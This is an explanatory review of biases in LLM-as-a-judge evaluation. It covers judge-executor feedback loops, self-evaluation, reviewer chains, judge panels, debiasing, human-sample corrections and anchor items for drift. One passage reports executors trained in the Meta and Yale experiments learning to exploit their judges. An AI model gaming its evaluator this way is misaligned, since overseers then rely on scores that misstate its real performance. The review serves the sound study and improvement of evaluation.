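In *Contagion Networks*, Liu had three DeepSeek-chat agents judge one another's answers. Their prompts favoured structure, evidence or a balance. Liu measured γ, the relative change in an agent's strategy weights after 20 rounds under another agent's verdicts, and found values from 0.157 to 0.352.

Random verdicts would explain part of this. The paper's update rule multiplies the winning strategy's weight by 1.08 and the losing one's by 0.96. If five strategies start with equal weights and coin flips decide 20 verdicts, γ averages about 0.15. The lowest value therefore matches what chance produces, but the highest is more than twice that, so it probably isn't due to luck alone.

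Liu combines the γ values into one number, ρ, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with ones on its diagonal and the γ values elsewhere. He interprets a ρ above 1 as a preference that grows as it spreads through the network. But any positive γ makes ρ exceed 1, as he acknowledges, and coin flips would give about 1.3. He measured 1.402 for three DeepSeek agents and 1.296 for a mix of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. The higher value for the single-model network, if anything, contradicts his earlier claim that cross-model evaluation is the main risk, though the mixed network's value is no higher than chance.

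He also reports that using three judges instead of one reduced the effect by 68.9% on average over four runs. A committee of judges can cancel out preferences that its members don't share, but the five judges in Yue and Vance's experiment had the same preferences.

Liu's other remedy, having the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts, reduced γ by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other, though smaller steps alone would also lower γ. The reductions shrank to 14% and 21% when Liu compared the probabilities with plain verdicts that moved the weights equally for wins and losses.

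Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a judge always gives numbered steps a 55% chance of being better, their weight rises by 0.08 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.008 per comparison. If it picks them outright 55% of the time and each verdict moves the weight by 0.08 up or down, the average rise is also 0.008. Using probabilities only reduces the random fluctuation around that average.

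### Is a loop with self-evaluation safer?

Wang's experiment comes closest to an answer. One executor was a Qwen2.5-1.5B model, and its judges included the chat version of the same model and Llama-3.2-3B. These two judges were about equally good at telling the executor's right answers from its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by about the same amount under both. But the Qwen judge started accepting 30% of the errors it would previously have caught after about 17 training steps, compared with about 34 for the Llama judge.

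This doesn't support Liu's idea that self-evaluation protects an agent. It doesn't prove the opposite either, because each pairing had only two runs and the judges also differed in size and prompt format. The Meta and Yale experiments also don't suggest that using a judge from the same model family offers any protection. A Qwen3 executor learned to exploit the non-reasoning judges built from Qwen3, just as the Llama executor did.

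Yue and Vance had more success with a different way of using a model's own outputs. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the executor and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 agreed. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned points. On average, executors trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the real answers, and they refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals that they could answer. The method did worse for Qwen on one dataset, where its samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

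That method is not self-evaluation in the usual sense, because the model never reads and scores an answer, and the votes stay fixed while it trains. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take two models that judge equally well, train each on its own scores and on the other's, and check the results against correct answers.

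## Which evaluation designs expose or reduce the bias?

The easiest precautions are hiding names from the judge and showing it each pair of answers in both orders. Others need extra judges, human scores or regular checks on the judge. The table lists them from least to most demanding. A shared error is one that all the judges make.

| Design | Severity | Pair-specific bias | Shared error | Later change in the judge |
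|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden names, both orders | Remains | Removes only the effect of names | Remains | Remains |
| Second judge from another family | Shows the difference between judges | Shows the difference between judges | Remains | Shows it if only one judge changes |
| Panel of judges | Averages it | Reduces biases that differ between judges | Remains | Dilutes it if few judges change |
| Human-scored sample | Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it | Remains after the sampling date |
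| Fixed anchor items | Detects changes | Remains | Remains | Detects it |

### Hiding names and swapping the order

Hiding the executors' names stops a judge from reacting to a label, but the judge can still react to a familiar style. Hiding the names doesn't always reduce self-preference. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which large models favoured their own answers more when the names were hidden, while small models did so more when the names were shown.

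Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments and removes position bias from the average, but it leaves other preferences in place. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge favors executor A's style and picks A 80% of the time when its answer comes first and 40% when it comes second. A's average is 60%, and the 10 points above 50% come from the preference for its style.

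### A second judge that reviews the first

A second judge can score the answers independently, which shows where the two judges differ but not which one is right. It can also review the first judge's reasoning and give the final verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review with Qwen2.5-72B as the first model.

The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people or leading experts chose a wrong option, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion. The reviewer received the question, the cue, and the first model's reasoning and answer, with no warning about bias. Each percentage below is the share of correct final answers to 200 questions.

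| Setup | Majority | Experts | Distraction | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed by Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |

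With the expert cue, review within the Qwen family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%, and review by GPT-4o raised it to 82.8%. Wang and colleagues argue that related models share training and therefore blind spots, so a reviewer from the same family misses some of the same mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The same-family chain started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so the two reviewers, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, read different reasoning. GPT-4o was also more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B under the expert cue when it answered alone (78.0%). A fair test would compare reviewers that are equally accurate alone and have them review the same answers.

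Kimi-K2.5 resisted bias best when it worked alone, with the highest accuracy on three of the four cues, but it was the worst reviewer on the majority and expert cues. Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a cue and correcting another model's reasoning are separate abilities.

Kimi's failure is so large that something else may also have gone wrong. With the majority cue, Kimi alone was right on 87.5% of the questions and Qwen alone on 83.0%, so both must have been right on at least 70.5%. Yet the chain was right on only 40%. On at least 30% of the questions, then, Kimi received a correct answer that it had also given when working alone, but ended with a wrong one. Qwen's reasoning may have misled Kimi, or the program may have failed to read some of Kimi's replies. The share of unreadable replies would help settle this.

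Wang and colleagues then chose a reviewer for each type of cue, using GLM-5 for the user's opinion and GPT-4o for the rest. On held-out questions, this raised average accuracy from 80.5% without review to 88.4%. But Kimi alone averaged 88.6% over the full set of questions, so a developer who can replace the first model may gain as much by using Kimi instead. The method also requires knowing which type of cue is present. Because the cues were in the questions, these results don't show that a reviewer would correct a judge's preference for one executor's style.

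### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different model families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less bias towards the judges' own families.

Averaging scores across a panel of judges dilutes any preference that only some of them have. If one of three judges favours executor A by 0.15 points and the others are neutral, the panel's average favours A by 0.05, but if all three favour A by 0.15, the average does too.

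Later results are less encouraging about panels that simply count votes. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-PRE*, compared judges' choices between two answers with human preferences on three tasks. (This is another team again from the two led by a Chen in earlier sections.)

| Judge | Summaries (%) | Open questions (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Panel without selection | 74.0 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
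| Panel selected by automatic tests | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.6 |

The panel of unselected judges did worse than GPT-4 alone on two of the three tasks. To pass the automatic tests, a judge had to give consistent verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, prefer relevant answers to well-written irrelevant ones, and be more confident on easy comparisons than on hard ones. These tests need no human labels, but the panel selected with them only matched GPT-4 or slightly outperformed it.

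How a panel combines its verdicts also matters. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had judges select the best of ten answers by Qwen2-72B. Averaged over five benchmarks, the selected answers scored 53.1 when Qwen2-72B was the judge and 53.7 when three small models took a majority vote. The score rose to 57.0 when the team combined the small models' verdicts and removed contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Removing contradictions from Qwen2-72B's verdicts raised its score to 55.0, so part of the gain did not depend on using a panel.

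Barring models from scoring themselves does not remove family preference. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), eight models set questions, answered them and scored one another, but never themselves. Even with reference answers, OpenAI's models gave one another higher scores, though better answers could explain part of this.

### When the panel shares an error

When judges' errors are correlated, adding more judges makes a result look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. An analysis that treats their votes as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of 2.85, so its error bars should be about 1.7 times as wide. Changing the judges' family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the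 shared errors.

Voting could not have corrected the items that all nine judges in the panel described earlier got wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that in about half of the mistakes on these items, the judges found a contradiction that the reference label didn't support.

The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 in that panel, so it matters which judges a developer combines. The formula for effective votes gives 1.7 votes for the least correlated pair and 1.2 for the most correlated pair. But finding the better pair requires reference labels.

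### Adjusting ratings until the judges agree

UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, tries to correct each judge without human labels. It starts from Elo ratings, a system developed for chess in which a player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability implied by the two ratings. K, normally fixed at 32, limits how much one comparison can change a rating. An executor with an expected result of 0.6 therefore gains 32 × (1 − 0.6) = 12.8 points for a win.

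In UDA, a small neural network sets K and softens the result for each comparison. Its inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. If the winner closely resembles the judge's answer, the network might cut K to 16 and count the win as 0.7, so the executor gains only 1.6 points. During training, the network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all judges.

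Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, and judge the answers. They report that self-preference ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-flash, measured as relative changes in win rate. The 2026 conference version of *UDA* gives the underlying figures: GPT-4o's win rate fell from 42% under the average judge to 26% under its own judgment, while GLM-4-flash's rose from 18% to 34%. Both changed by 16 percentage points, so the relative changes differ in size only because the starting win rates were different. The comparison also assumes that the average judge is correct. GPT-4o may have underrated itself, or the other judges may have overrated it.

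UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 59% on ArenaHard and by 63% on a second set of 100 prompts with human labels. On the second set, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812, but simply averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave 0.89. Averaging is therefore better for anyone who has already run all ten judges, and UDA is useful mainly for correcting one judge when rerunning the whole panel would cost too much. The human labels came from an annotation team at Zhipu AI, which developed three of the ten models.

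Another version of UDA, which had no access to the judge's own answer, increased agreement between judges even further, but its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no adjustment. Greater agreement between judges can therefore accompany worse judgments.

The same problem arises when all the judges lean the same way. Suppose A and B are equally good, but three judges favour A by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points. Moving all three to their average removes their disagreement, but each still favours A by 0.2. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method, that the judges' total absolute bias can't increase, and in this example it stays at 0.6. Moving judges towards their average reduces the total only when they lean in opposite directions. The team acknowledges that UDA may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

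### Correcting scores with a human-scored sample

Prediction-powered inference, the correction described earlier, uses human scores, so it can remove an error that all the judges share. A crossed design uses the same human-scored answers for all the judges.

Suppose two executors, A and B, each answer 1,200 questions. A judge scores every answer, and people check a random 200 from each executor. The judge accepts 73% of A's answers and 71% of B's, both in the checked sample and among the other 1,000.

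| | Executor A | Executor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the sample | 120 | 140 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers in the sample | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 32 | 9 |
| Judge's score on the other 1,000 answers | 73% ± 2.8 | 71% ± 2.8 |
| Human score on the sample | 60% ± 6.8 | 70% ± 6.4 |
| Corrected score | 60% ± 6.4 | 70% ± 4.8 |

For A, the judge wrongly rejects 6 answers and wrongly accepts 32, so the correction is (6 − 32) ÷ 200 = −13 percentage points. For B, the correction is (7 − 9) ÷ 200 = −1 point. The judge placed A slightly ahead, but after correction B leads by 10 points.

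The error bar of the corrected score has to include the uncertainty of both the judge's average and the correction:

95% error bar = 1.96 × √(variance of judge's verdicts ÷ 1,000 + variance of human-minus-judge differences ÷ 200)

For A, the error bar on the corrected score is 1.96 × √(0.197 ÷ 1,000 + 0.173 ÷ 200), or 6.4 points. The error bar on the judge's uncorrected score is 2.8 points, but it accounts only for which questions happened to be in the test, and the range it gives is far from the true score of about 60%. The corrected error bar is wider because the correction depends on just 200 answers. For A, it is barely narrower than the error bar from the human sample alone, because the judge makes so many mistakes. For B, using the judge's verdicts narrows the error bar from 6.4 points to 4.8.

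Sometimes the human labels come from another set of answers, such as an earlier round of testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that suits this case:

true share = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. For A, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.60, so the formula gives (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 60%, as before.

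But an evaluator who labels only A's answers and applies the same error rates to B will get (0.71 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 56%. This puts B behind A again, because the judge catches far more of B's mistakes than of A's, while the calculation uses A's rate for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any correction they share between executors and to report q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each executor. This value is 0.55 for A and 0.80 for B, a difference large enough to warn against sharing the correction. A low value also magnifies sampling errors, because the correction divides by it.

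### Fixed anchor items

The correction is no longer valid if the judge changes. When an executor's average score falls, either its answers have become worse or the judge has become harsher. Anchor items, a fixed set of old answers with human scores, help distinguish the two. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. The executor can't affect them, so if the judge's scores for them shift by more than noise would explain, the judge has changed.

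Suppose an executor's average score on new answers drops from 3.9 to 3.1 between May and June, and the same judge scores four anchor items in both months.

| Anchor item | Human score | Judge in May | Judge in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.25 |

The judge's average for the anchors fell by 0.75 points, from 0.50 above the human average to 0.25 below it. If its scores for new answers fell by the same amount, this accounts for nearly all of the executor's 0.80-point drop. If the anchors' scores had not changed from May to June, the executor would be the more likely cause. The judge's scores also moved closer to the human scores in this example, so a better judge can make an unchanged executor look worse.

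Four items are far too few in practice, because a judge's scores vary even when nothing has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used 200 anchors and had the judge score one of them for every five new items. Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash without flagging the change to the monitoring program. The program detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

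The program never attributed this change to the executor, but its main alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. A stricter prompt for the same judge was a harder test because it lowered the executor's scores. If the anchors raised an alarm no more than 300 items after the executor's scores did, the program attributed the drop to the judge. On chatbot answers, it correctly did so in 110 of 120 runs and attributed the drop to the executor in the other 10. The executor had also changed in half of those 120 runs, but the program still attributed the drop only to the judge. The executor therefore needs a new test after any alarm attributed to the judge.

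Frequent checks also need a statistical test that accounts for repeated testing. Li tried the common practice of testing for a change after every new anchor score, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Those risks accumulate, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own method limits the risk over the entire run to 10%, however often someone checks the results.

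Anchors would also have helped investigate GPT-4o's apparent change between May and June, because Liu could have sent the same fixed comparisons through both gateways on the same day and compared the replies.

### What an evaluation should report

A model name alone doesn't identify which model answered, so every report should include the judge's exact snapshot, the dates of the calls, and the access route, including any gateway between the evaluator and the developer.

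Evaluators should publish the full prompt, including the scoring criteria and the order of the answers. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that natural-looking edits to the criteria could pass standard checks and still lower a judge's accuracy on the intended task by up to 27.9%. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that small edits can also make a judge's replies break the required format.

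The rate of invalid verdicts matters because the way the program counts them changes the measured win rate. Suppose a judge compares two executors 1,000 times, picks A 500 times and B 400 times, and gives 100 invalid verdicts. A's win rate is 50% if the program counts the invalid verdicts as losses for A, 56% if it leaves them out, and 60% if it counts them as wins.

Reports on feedback loops should include a chance baseline from a coin-flip judge, like the one calculated earlier for Liu's γ. Every report should also give the number of complete runs, including failed and excluded ones, and state which sources of random variation the error bars cover. For instance, repeating the judgments on the same answers doesn't show how much the scores would change with different questions.

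Evaluators should publish each judge's score for each executor. If one judge puts A ahead by 0.3 and another puts B ahead by 0.3, the average shows a tie, and readers who see only the average can't tell that the winner depends on the judge.
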